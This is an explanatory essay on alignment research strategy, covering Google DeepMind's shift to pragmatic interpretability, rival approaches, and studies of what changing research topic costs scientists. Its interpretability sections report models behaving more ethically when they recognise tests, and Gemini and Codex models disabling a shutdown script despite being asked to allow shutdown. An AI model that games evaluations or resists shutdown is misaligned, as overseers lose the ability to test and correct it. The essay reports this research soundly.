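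Nanda once saw a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and he now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one, which is his main reason for staying in the field. Developers can use partial understanding to test a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents afterwards. Monitoring has to be cheap, because an expensive check could double what Google spends on running Gemini. Linear probes, which had beaten sparse autoencoders (SAEs), are very cheap. Nanda also took encouragement from a study in which Lisa Schut, Been Kim and others taught chess grandmasters a concept that the program AlphaZero had discovered by itself. They built a course around problems that AlphaZero could solve and the grandmasters could not. He warned that this was the only case he knew of in which people had extracted superhuman knowledge from a model, and that it had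 been laborious.

The argument for staying depends more on what these researchers are good at than on any shortage of attention to the field. Nanda doesn't claim there is a shortage, and in the interview summary Wiblin lists reasons why interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. In his December talk, Nanda mentioned the researchers' experience of working with a model's internals, even when the aim is to control the model rather than explain it. They are also used to investigating why a model did something when there are many possible explanations, and they have tools, such as SAEs, for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of.

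### Why the team changed course

Google DeepMind changed direction partly because the models had become more interesting to study. Researchers had discussed for years whether models would behave differently when tested, but before 2025 they had hardly ever seen it happen. Now they could study it directly, along with models that cheated on tasks or seemed to resist control.

The other reason was that the team had become disappointed with reverse engineering, as Redwood's leaders had three years before. SAEs still left part of a network's activations unexplained, and larger ones kept finding new concepts in the part that smaller ones had missed. When researchers disable one component of a network, others often take over its work, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the component was doing. Current systems are even harder to reverse engineer because they write long chains of reasoning and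 use other software as they go. The team's impression was that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Nearly all of the field's successes had come from studying the clear structure.

The team also regretted how much of 2024 it had spent on reducing the SAEs' reconstruction error, since nobody could say how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. Nanda doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year. According to Wiblin, the SAEs for the Gemma 2 models took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as GPT-3.

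### Choosing a task and trying the easy methods first

The team now starts with a theory of change and uses it to pick a "North Star", a goal that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI. One such goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when people test them. The team then looks for a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the North Star. On a badly chosen one, a lie detector that only works when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score, even though it would miss every model that lies competently.

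Once they have a task, the researchers try the simplest methods that might work, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, training a probe, or steering the model. They develop a new method only if these fail.

The team's favourite example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action whenever it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the activations for a prompt such as "you're in a test", subtracted those for a prompt such as "you are talking to a real user", and removed the resulting direction from the model's activations as it worked. The rate rose to about 8%. Using SAEs worked no better than using this one pair of prompts. The direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so removing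 it might have caused the misbehaviour instead of exposing it. Google DeepMind's team thinks this unlikely but says researchers have to check for it.

### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

One of the team's own investigations shows the whole procedure. A model working through a series of maths problems at a computer terminal learns that the machine will shut down before the model can finish. The shutdown script is on the same computer, and the model can disable it. Some models did disable it, occasionally even after being told "please let us shut you down". Nanda thought this might be an early case of an AI system protecting itself, though his manager found it boring.

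The team's North Star was to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is. As a proxy task, it tried to explain this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro well enough to find a small change to the prompt that would stop it. Most methods that use a model's internals take a lot of compute on a model that large, so Senthooran Rajamanoharan began by reading Gemini's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Gemini often reasoned that it had been told to solve ten problems and could not do so if the machine shut down. Sometimes it reasoned that the problems were very easy, so the script might be the real puzzle.

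This suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. To test this, the team told Gemini either that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems or that another model would finish them. The resistance disappeared in both cases. The team also told Gemini that after the task they would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one. Gemini let this happen, though a model that wanted to preserve itself should have objected to this most strongly. The team ended the investigation there, having used no interpretability tool more advanced than reading the model's output. Nanda called this "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques".

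The changes to the prompt are stronger evidence than the chain of thought, which can mislead. In another study Nanda worked on, models sometimes agreed both that magnesium has a larger atomic number than aluminium and that the reverse is true, and gave a plausible argument each time. But the explanation may not hold for other models. Some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted when Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave them the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's team suspects that models specialised for programming tend to pursue anything that looks like a coding puzzle, but it could not check because it has no access to those models.

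### A time limit for curiosity

Many projects start from a researcher's curiosity, without a task in mind. The team allows this but recommends choosing a setting where discoveries are likely to matter, such as models that reason at length, and fixing a time limit in advance. Its own target is two weeks. When the time is up, the researchers look for a task that would test whether their findings are true. If they can't find one, they may extend the limit once; otherwise, they should try something else.

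Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked roughly this way in a project that the team supervised. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, the earlier version without reasoning training. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue quite well. They guessed that it could already backtrack but failed to do so at the right times, and only then designed a task to test the idea. The base model wrote the answers, and the reasoning model's only role was to prompt it occasionally to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

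Lindsey, whose results the team admires, works with fewer restrictions. He finds tasks useful for checking final results but not for guiding research, and he is wary of focusing on them. In one project under him, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and could then test whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have failed if the researchers had insisted on a task at the start. Even the Sonnet 4.5 result began with someone wondering what would happen if the model believed it was talking to real users.

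The team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and is among the first to look inside new models, where there is plenty to find. Most researchers have neither advantage. But Google DeepMind's team also has early access to powerful models, so by its own reasoning it could be more patient. The two-week limit makes most sense as a precaution against spending too long on fascinating problems, which the team thinks interpretability researchers, itself included, tend to do.

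### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team expressing a personal view, defends the goal that Google DeepMind had dropped. It compares pragmatic methods to finding a fault in a program by printing messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer can easily form the wrong picture. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at every step and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. This would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is aligned or that it is scheming.

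Another argument is that AGI will probably differ greatly from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, whereas a method that only seems to work could fail without warning.

The essay also disputes that ambitious research lacks clear tests. Redwood's circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" contained more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. OpenAI's researchers have since trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. In these models, they found circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. To check a circuit, they replaced every activation outside it with its average over ordinary text and confirmed that the model could still do the task.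 This test is slightly stricter than the one Redwood's circuit had to pass, but weaker than full causal scrubbing.

This is real progress, but only on new models that the researchers built to be easier to understand. The essay's guess is that the techniques could be extended to existing models, though it states that the method itself cannot scale to the most capable systems. The hope is that an understandable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, would teach researchers enough to produce an understandable GPT-2, and so on. The essay reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests its author can think of.

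A commenter on the essay questioned whether the goal of full understanding is coherent. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is impossible, because models contain far more detail than a person can remember. Even if the person can take as long as necessary over each question, they could be certain of an answer only after ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might make it wrong. Ambitious researchers could settle for answers that are more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, but then it is unclear what makes the work ambitious. The commenter still wanted such research to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

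Another commenter gave a better reason for the ambition. If developers use a deception detector to decide which version of a model to keep, they will tend to keep versions that the detector doesn't flag, whether or not those versions are honest. Using the detector sparingly slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If developers understood what had caused the deception, they might be able to correct the cause instead of selecting models that hide the deception. Pragmatic researchers can doubt that such understanding will come in time, but they can't answer the objection by pointing to a probe that works perfectly today.

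### Do tasks crowd out discovery?

Other critics objected to how the team chooses its problems. One commenter on the announcement argued that people can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked the reader to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. The commenter saw the change as part of a wider retreat, in which much of the field had stopped trying to solve alignment and was instead producing evidence to persuade politicians. Rohin Shah, whose advice the team credits in its announcement, replied that many people do think they can reduce the risk substantially by practical steps, and that nearly all progress happens this way. The commenter then withdrew some of the stronger wording, but still thought that only work aimed at fundamental understanding was reliably beneficial.

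Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, made a similar case from the history of science. Venice's senators doubled Galileo's salary after he showed them distant ships through his telescope. He also pointed it at the sky, though he had no practical reason to, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the great astronomical questions of his time and was not just idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the passage to give Galileo's curiosity a clear target, which is closer to what the team recommends. But Bau's goals differ from the team's. He runs an interpretability laboratory and thinks helping people keep understanding a world full of intelligent machines is more important than catching deceptive ones. He also wants to know what thinking is, even if the answer has no use.

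Comparison with baselines can also bias a field. Researchers who study a model's internals must do extra work, yet they compete with people who only change the prompt. If only the projects that win these comparisons continue, the field may drop work that taught it a great deal about models but improved no score. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the new strategy but warns of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. As researchers work harder on a proxy task, it may become a worse measure of progress toward the real goal.

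The team had anticipated much of this. It agrees that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and thinks some of the field should do it, though its own members disagree about how much there should be. But it expects too many people to choose such work because they enjoy it, so it wants the next researcher to be more practical. It also notes that some tasks measure understanding, such as the auditing game with the hidden objective. To guard against Goodhart's law, it advises researchers to keep looking for ways in which progress on the task could stop serving the goal, and to change the task when that happens.

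These replies are reasonable, but they depend on today's models being a good guide to future ones. In the same discussion, a reader gave the example of forcing a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is", a simple trick that works well now. A more capable model may notice the trick and not fall for it. The reader therefore preferred to test methods on models that researchers have altered to resemble future ones. One of the team replied that such models are good for testing a specific prediction but poor for exploration, because researchers may end up studying quirks they introduced themselves.

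The team said that it was giving up in a strictly technical sense, but that it felt better than before about its real goal of making AGI go well. A long-standing sceptic of interpretability thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable, but thanked Nanda for announcing it because "most people pivot quietly".

### Taking the weights apart

Lee Sharkey responded to the problems with SAEs by pursuing the same goal with a different method. He had helped to introduce SAEs to the field. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page, he worked on them at the company Conjecture before co-founding Apollo Research, which is best known for testing whether models scheme. In January 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) presented a method from Apollo that splits up a network's weights instead of its activations.

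An SAE describes what a network represents at some point but not how its weights do the calculation. Parameter decomposition writes each layer's table of weights as a sum of simpler tables, each of which ideally does one job. A very small example, with semicolons between the rows, is

[3 −1; 1 3] = [1 1; 2 2] + [2 −2; −1 1]

For the input (1, 1), the whole table and the first of the simpler tables both give (2, 4). The second gives (0, 0), so researchers could delete it without changing the result. For the input (1, −1), they could delete the first instead. Both calculations use all four original weights, and nobody could tell by looking at the weights one at a time that the layer does two separate jobs.

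Real networks have no such obvious split, so the researchers find one by training. The parts must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. A second network estimates how necessary each part is on a scale from 0 to 1, and training pushes these estimates down. Deleting any combination of the unnecessary parts, wholly or partly, must also leave the output unchanged. This rules out solutions in which two parts cancel each other, so that deleting both changes nothing but deleting only one changes the output.

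The researchers who developed the method soon changed employers. In June 2025, AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced Sharkey as having recently left Apollo. Later that month, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Sharkey published a version of the method that needed less compute, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. All three listed their employer as Goodfire, an interpretability company, although Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their part at Apollo. They had moved to keep working on the same agenda, unlike Nanda's team, which changed its agenda without leaving Google DeepMind.

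The June version tested random deletions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead searched for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal would do the most damage. They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, the first full language model to be decomposed this way. They report that many of the parts were easy to interpret, and that the method rebuilt the model's behaviour from fewer active parts than rival methods needed for the same accuracy. It could also separate calculations spread over several attention heads, which had been difficult with earlier methods. As a demonstration, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

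This kind of edit is closer to a practical task than reconstruction error is, because it tests whether the researchers can predict what a change will do. But the model is about 400 times smaller than the largest Gemma 3 model, and most of the comparisons were with other methods of decomposing networks. Google DeepMind's team had said it would welcome a complicated method, including one from ambitious reverse engineering, if it demonstrably worked on an important task.

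### What both sides had produced by late 2026

The Google DeepMind team had written that it didn't much care whether people called it a mechanistic interpretability team, and it has since published research updates as the Language Model Interpretability team. In one of its first projects under the new strategy, it searched the records of Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour. The team found some awareness of being tested and signs of something like frustration, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading".

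Google DeepMind has also kept testing new tools sceptically. One is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in plain words. In March 2026 Arya Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published a post titled "Current activation oracles are hard to use", which *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) cites.

Some of the team's views have spread. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that the field mainly lacks ways to judge whether its findings are useful, rather than new methods, though it says this is not meant to play down exploratory research. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six approaches and regard none as best for every purpose. They cite the Sonnet 4.5 work as an example of the pragmatic philosophy, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour in a way that mattered for safety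 without fully explaining how it recognised a test.

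## What changing topic costs researchers in other sciences

Alignment is too small and new for anyone to have compared the careers of many researchers who changed agenda with those who did not, but economists and psychologists have studied similar choices in larger groups. Some measured what happened to scientists who moved to new topics or narrowly missed a grant. Others studied why people keep funding a failing project and how they cope with giving up a goal.

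### How far a researcher has moved

The largest study, by Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and covers 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. It uses "pivot" for any shift in direction, however small. To measure a shift, Hill and colleagues count how often an author's papers from the previous three years cite each journal, which gives a list of numbers, u. They make a second list, v, for the author's new paper. Then

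pivot size = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v means multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding up the results, and |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in u. Pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them.

Suppose a physicist's recent papers cite a physics journal 30 times, a statistics journal 40 times and a medical journal never. Her new paper cites the statistics journal four times and the medical journal three times. The sum of the products is 30 × 0 + 40 × 4 + 0 × 3 = 160, and the square roots of the summed squares are 50 for her recent papers and 5 for the new one. Her pivot size is therefore 1 − 160/(50 × 5), or 0.36.

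Three researchers who published on COVID-19 illustrate the scale. One moved from the statistics of crime to forecasting the spread of the virus and scored 0.95. Another moved from HIV and influenza to COVID-19 vaccines and scored 0.51. The third had already studied a related coronavirus in camels and scored 0.18.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with large pivots are far less likely to be hits. In a straight-line fit to the papers of 2010, the chance of a hit falls from about 9% at a pivot size of 0 to about 2% at a pivot size of 1. Average citations also fall, from about 30% above the norm for the smallest pivots to about 55% below it for the largest. Journals eventually accepted almost all the preprints with the smallest pivots, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest. When scientists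 move to another of the database's 22 broad fields, their chance of a hit falls by about 40%.

Some of this gap exists because scientists who make large moves differ from those who make small ones. If weaker scientists change topic more often, papers on new topics will do worse even if changing topic does no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared each scientist's papers with one another. In one sample, the estimated loss between a pivot size of 0 and 1 shrank from 7.5 percentage points to 4.1, so differences between people accounted for almost half of it. The rest could still have causes other than the move, such as a scientist putting less effort into a paper outside her main field.

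The penalty for changing topic has grown over time. Larger pivots were associated with fewer hits in 93.5% of 153 scientific fields, and this relationship became steeper between 1970 and 2019 in 88.2% of the 153 fields. Patents followed a similar pattern. One plausible reason is that each field now requires more specialised knowledge, which makes it harder for outsiders to catch up, but the trend alone can't confirm this.

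The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version, argued that the benefits of pivoting needed more attention and that the rewards might come later. It also questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field. The published version partly answers these objections by showing that the penalty remains when the researchers use fields and when they count citations over two, five or ten years. But counting one paper's citations for longer does not show whether a scientist's third or fourth paper on the new topic does better than the first.

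### Moves that people did not plan

Most researchers who change topic choose when to do it, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Hill and colleagues therefore studied 13,455 retracted papers, since a retraction can push researchers out of a topic by undermining work that relied on the paper. They compared scientists who had relied on a retracted paper, but had no part in writing it, with similar scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

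Among researchers who had cited a retracted paper more than once, average pivot size rose by 0.037 after the retraction, relative to the comparison group, and the share of hits fell by 0.7 percentage points. If the extra pivoting caused the whole fall, moving 0.1 further lowers the share of hits by about 1.9 points, well over twice the drop that the ordinary comparison between papers suggests. Perhaps forced moves go worse than planned ones. But a retraction might also make other scientists less willing to cite anything connected with the topic, including papers by people who stayed, in which case the estimate would overstate the effect of pivoting.

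A smaller test used a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology experiments and failed to reproduce many of the results. Scientists who had repeatedly cited the failed studies later pivoted slightly more and produced fewer hits. Taken literally, the estimate implies a full pivot lowers the chance of a hit by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise because only 843 scientists were affected, but the impossible figure is also a reason not to attribute the whole loss to the change of topic.

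COVID-19 drew scientists to a new topic rather than driving them from an old one. Papers from 2020 had not had time to collect citations, so the team judged them by how often each journal had published hits in the past. Researchers who moved further to work on the virus still did worse on this measure, despite the high demand for results. Larger pivots went with lower scores in only 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers that year, though many fields had few COVID-19 papers to compare.

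Scientists who began studying the virus also worked in larger teams, with 1.5 more co-authors than was normal in their fields, and more often with people they had not worked with before. Both were associated with higher scores, but neither removed the penalty. An experienced collaborator may well make a change of topic more successful but still leave it riskier than staying with the old one.

### Moving early in a career

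Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty even in the first three years after a scientist's first paper, when the scientist has had little time to build up expertise. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier stage in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at a large American university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. After allowing for grades and other differences, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about as much as a drop of 0.06 in grade average on a four-point scale.

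Students who had changed subject also graduated more slowly. At any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7% lower than for students who had stayed in their subject. The two groups published about as much and received about as many citations. The penalty at admission seemed about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the new field. This difference could have been due to chance on the main measure of distance, but it was clearer on two others.

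*Become a better you* (2021) reports a contrary result. It compares scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones, and those who had moved further were more likely to have raised their average number of citations. One possible explanation, mentioned in the study, is that some scientists move into "hot" fields where every paper receives more citations. Hill and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing papers only within the same field and year. The two studies also measure different things, and both could be right, since a first paper on a new topic may do badly even if the move eventually benefits the scientist's career. The 2021 study could also make moving look better than it was, because anyone who gave up soon after moving would have few later papers to count.

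### Just below the funding line

A failed agenda is also a setback, whether or not it leads to a move. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied young scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for an R01 grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average. Reviewers score each proposal, and the NIH mostly funds those above a cutoff. The researchers compared 561 applicants just above the cutoff with 623 just below it. The two groups were alike beforehand on all 11 characteristics checked, including past citations and the reputation of their institutions, so luck probably played a large part in who got funded.

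Scientists who narrowly missed a grant were more likely to leave the NIH system. Wang and colleagues estimate that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of leaving it permanently over the next ten years. Some of these people will have continued in science with other funding. Winners did not always stay either. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, found that 43% of the 1,496 scientists who received a first grant of this kind from the agency's institute for allergy and infectious diseases failed to win another.

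Surprisingly, 16.1% of the remaining near misses' papers over the first five years were hits, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The near misses published about as many papers, though each received $0.29 million less in NIH funding, and their work was more likely to contribute to clinical trials. Their advantage in hits lasted through the second five years.

Selection could produce this result without anyone improving. If a near miss drives out the weakest 12 of every 100 scientists, the average of the remaining 88 goes up. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed the winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, which raised the remaining winners' hit rate as much as possible. The near-miss group still did better. The test is demanding because the scientists who really dropped out are unlikely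 to have been exactly those with the lowest hit rates.

The researchers also estimated the effect of funding using whether a score fell above or below the line, instead of whether the person got the money, in case officials had made exceptions for certain people. The near misses were again ahead, but the p-values were 0.041 for hits and 0.046 for citations, just under the usual limit of 0.05. There is therefore good evidence that selection doesn't fully explain the near misses' lead, but the size of any real improvement is uncertain.

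Nobody knows why the near misses improved. Wang and colleagues checked whether they had changed research direction, tried more novel ideas, found better collaborators or moved to other institutions. They found only a slight tendency to take up popular topics, and all these factors together did not explain the gap. Greater effort remains a possible explanation. So the study does not support the idea that setbacks help by making people change topic.

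A narrow rejection is also weak evidence against the idea itself, and many applicants try again with the same one. In *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications*, Doyle, Baiocchi and Kiernan (2021) compared first-time applicants who revised a rejected proposal with those who submitted a new one. They consider their findings consistent with advice to encourage resubmission. But people with encouraging reviews have more reason to resubmit, and carefully matching applicants may not remove that difference.

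### Why people keep funding failures

The penalty for moving gives people a sound reason to stay, but they may also stay for bad reasons, such as escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. Barry Staw demonstrated this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to act as the finance chief of a company in decline. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research. They then learned how the divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Other students made only the second decision and were told that someone else had made the first.

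Students who had picked a division themselves and saw it fail gave it about $13 million of the new money. In the other three conditions, the previously funded division got about $8 million to $9.5 million. Staw's explanation was that people want to justify their earlier choice. Giving a struggling division more money is not always a mistake, since it may need the money more, but that doesn't explain why it mattered who had made the first decision.

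Later results were mixed. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek found little sign of the effect in seven experimental comparisons about marketing decisions. But a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people invest more when they are responsible for the original choice or have already spent a lot. The effect seems real on average but depends on the situation. Reminding people what else they could do with the money tends to weaken it.

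Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Banks whose senior executives had left were more likely to acknowledge and write off bad loans afterwards. The new executives had no old decisions to defend, but they may also have wanted to report the losses while they could still blame their predecessors.

Redwood Research partly fits the pattern, because its leaders admit that they stopped their first projects too late. MIRI does not, because the people who started its private programme also ended it. The research on escalation can't show what happened in either case, but it suggests that the founder of an agenda should not be the only person who decides whether to continue it for another year.

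### Letting go and starting again

Psychologists have also studied how giving up a goal affects people. Carsten Wrosch, Michael Scheier and colleagues (2003) distinguished two abilities. Goal disengagement is withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal one can't reach, and goal reengagement is finding and starting to pursue other worthwhile goals. They used a questionnaire to ask students, adults of different ages and parents, including some whose children had cancer, how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing something important. People who found either step easier tended to report higher wellbeing.

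A 2020 meta-analysis of 31 samples by Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath found that reengagement predicted quality of life better than disengagement did, with a correlation of about 0.19 compared with 0.08. Squaring these correlations shows that reengagement accounts for under 4% of the differences in quality of life between people, and disengagement for under 1%. Disengagement was mainly associated with less distress, while reengagement was also associated with positive feelings such as a sense of purpose.

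These relationships are weak, and the evidence that they are causal is weaker still. Most of the studies rely on self-reports, and someone who is depressed will probably find it harder to take up a new goal, so the influence may run the other way. The questionnaires also start from the assumption that people have to give up the goal, while for a researcher with a disappointing agenda, the main uncertainty is usually whether the goal is out of reach. Still, the results are a modest reason for a researcher to start looking for the next project before closing the old one.

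### How much carries over to alignment

The general idea behind the pivot penalty probably applies to alignment, but the numbers do not. A scientist's twenty years of knowledge loses much of its value in a new field. Few alignment agendas are old enough for anyone to have that much to lose, and someone who moves from sparse autoencoders to linear probes can keep most of their skills. A theorist who takes up policy is more like the crime statistician who wrote about COVID-19. The results for new scientists and doctoral applicants suggest that even people early in their careers should expect some penalty.

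Pivot size is also a poor measure of distance in alignment research. Two agendas with opposite aims may cite papers from the same few machine-learning conferences, so a move between them hardly registers. Databases also treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a researcher who never changes topic can appear to pivot every year. Hill and colleagues suggest this as one reason why three small areas of computer science, including distributed computing, show no penalty, although larger areas do. The study also leaves out anyone with fewer than five papers, and much alignment research appears only in blog posts.

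Short projects make changing topic less risky. A biomedical scientist who chooses badly may lose a five-year grant, whereas an alignment researcher can often try a new topic for a few months and go back if it doesn't work. Because projects end more often, people have more chances to stop, which might make them less likely to escalate their commitment to a failing topic. But short projects also make it easy to leave a topic just before the expertise starts to produce results, and researchers can't tell from these studies when that would be.

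Private funding could make a pivot easier or harder. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots were much less likely to acknowledge a grant, probably because grants pay for particular plans. A private funder can instead pay for a person, including the months they spend learning a new subject. However, when a field has only a few funders, a researcher rejected by one has few others to ask. NIH applicants could reapply to a large agency, and alignment researchers with machine-learning skills can find well-paid work elsewhere. We can only guess whether more or fewer than 12.6% of alignment researchers leave after a near miss.

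The research on escalation of commitment and on giving up goals is easier to apply to alignment because it depends less on how a field organises its journals and grants. But students dividing imaginary money are in a very different situation from researchers who believe that a mistake could contribute to a catastrophe. That belief might make people more willing to drop a failing agenda, or more afraid of dropping one that could have worked.

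None of these studies measured whether research reduced the risk from AI, which can differ from how often it is cited. An evaluation may lead a company to delay a dangerous model without receiving any citations. The studies also mostly compare people who moved with people whose old topics were still productive. A researcher whose theory of change has failed is instead choosing between moving and continuing work that may no longer serve its purpose, so moving could be worthwhile even with a 40% lower chance of a successful paper.

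## What helps alignment researchers find new work in the field

Researchers whose agenda loses its backing may have to look for money instead of doing research, as Abram Demski did when he left MIRI. Anyone who drops an agenda needs an income while learning the next subject, and then an employer or funder who wants the new work. By late 2026 several funders would support people while they learned. Finding a job afterwards was harder, because employers were very selective.

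### Paying for the months in between

A transition grant supports someone while they prepare for different work. BlueDot, a British organisation that also runs courses, offers *Career Transition Grants* of $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. It has awarded 84 of them, totalling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each on average. Decisions take about two weeks. Applicants don't have to know which job they want, but they need recent work to show and a way to test their plan. Recipients send weekly updates and can't hold a job during the grant, even a part-time one. If they find a full-time job early, they return the unspent money. For smaller experiments, BlueDot's *Grants* page lists Rapid Grants of up to $20,000. BlueDot has awarded 1,359 of these, totalling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each on average.

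The larger funder Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, sets no fixed grant amount. Its *Career development and transition funding* gives examples lasting from three months to a year, including a physics PhD who spends six months learning machine learning and trying interpretability projects, and a professor who takes a year's sabbatical. People who already work on catastrophic risks are eligible, so a researcher leaving a failed agenda can apply. Coefficient Giving also pays for degrees, which BlueDot generally does not, and aims to answer within six weeks. For several weeks starting in May 2026, it assessed applications jointly with BlueDot, so applying to both during that time did not give a researcher two fully independent chances.

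One recipient, Bryce Cai, had co-founded a company that made biology software. He planned to spend his grant on introductory projects in interpretability and AI control, but changed course when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio offered him an internship. He instead built a test of how well AI agents can use biological tools to design proteins, and SecureBio later hired him. Cai estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. The grant also left him free to change his plan, which matters to someone who has just learned that their last plan was wrong.

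Many people with unusual proposals used to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026. According to EA Funds, which hosted it, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's head explained that other funders now offered transition grants and that he and his colleagues had other work they valued more. Grants to individuals had also caused legal complications for the charity responsible for the fund. EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants will typically be below $150,000. The old managers are putting much of their remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets several funders share the cost of a project. Its first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million,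 and individuals can apply.

Bridge funding keeps a person or group working until longer-term support arrives. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, lists two such grants to Lyptus Research in April 2026, of $100,000 and $50,000. Bridge funding can prevent a sound team from breaking up because a funding decision is late. But it can also keep a failing agenda going for another six months, whereas a transition grant at least requires researchers to describe what they will do next.

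### Fellowships and their alumni

The best-known training programme is MATS, which pairs fellows with experienced mentors for about three months. It is offering winter 2027 fellows a $19,200 stipend, free housing and meals, and $24,000 of computing. Over 80% of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month for the autumn 2026 group. Shorter programmes pay less. For example, Pivotal Research offered £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks in London in early 2026. Most fellows are new to the field, but some use a fellowship to start again, as Thomas Kwa did between MIRI and METR.

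MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier in the year, it reported 80% for alumni from before 2025. The lower figure doesn't show that prospects have worsened, because it includes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find work. MATS does not explain on its website how it calculated the 75%.

An older survey gives more detail. utilistrutil (2024), in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, reported that 78% of respondents from the first four programmes were working or interning on alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently. Only 72 people had replied, 46% of those eligible. The true share depends on the other 54%:

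lowest possible share = 0.46 × 0.78 ≈ 0.36

highest possible share = 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90

The first line is calculated as if nobody who ignored the survey was still in the field, and the second as if all of them were. Neither is likely, but people with good news are probably more willing to reply, so the true figure may well be below 78%. The definition is also generous, since interns and people doing research alone on their savings count the same as permanent employees.

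MATS counted full-time work separately in a smaller follow-up, about five months after the extension of its spring 2024 programme. Of the 18 people who took part, about eleven (61%) had full-time safety work and about three (17%) had no job. Among 647 participants and alumni of nine late-stage fellowships, including MATS, 11.1% had gone on to a further fellowship. They might have needed six months of support instead of three, or been unable to find a job.

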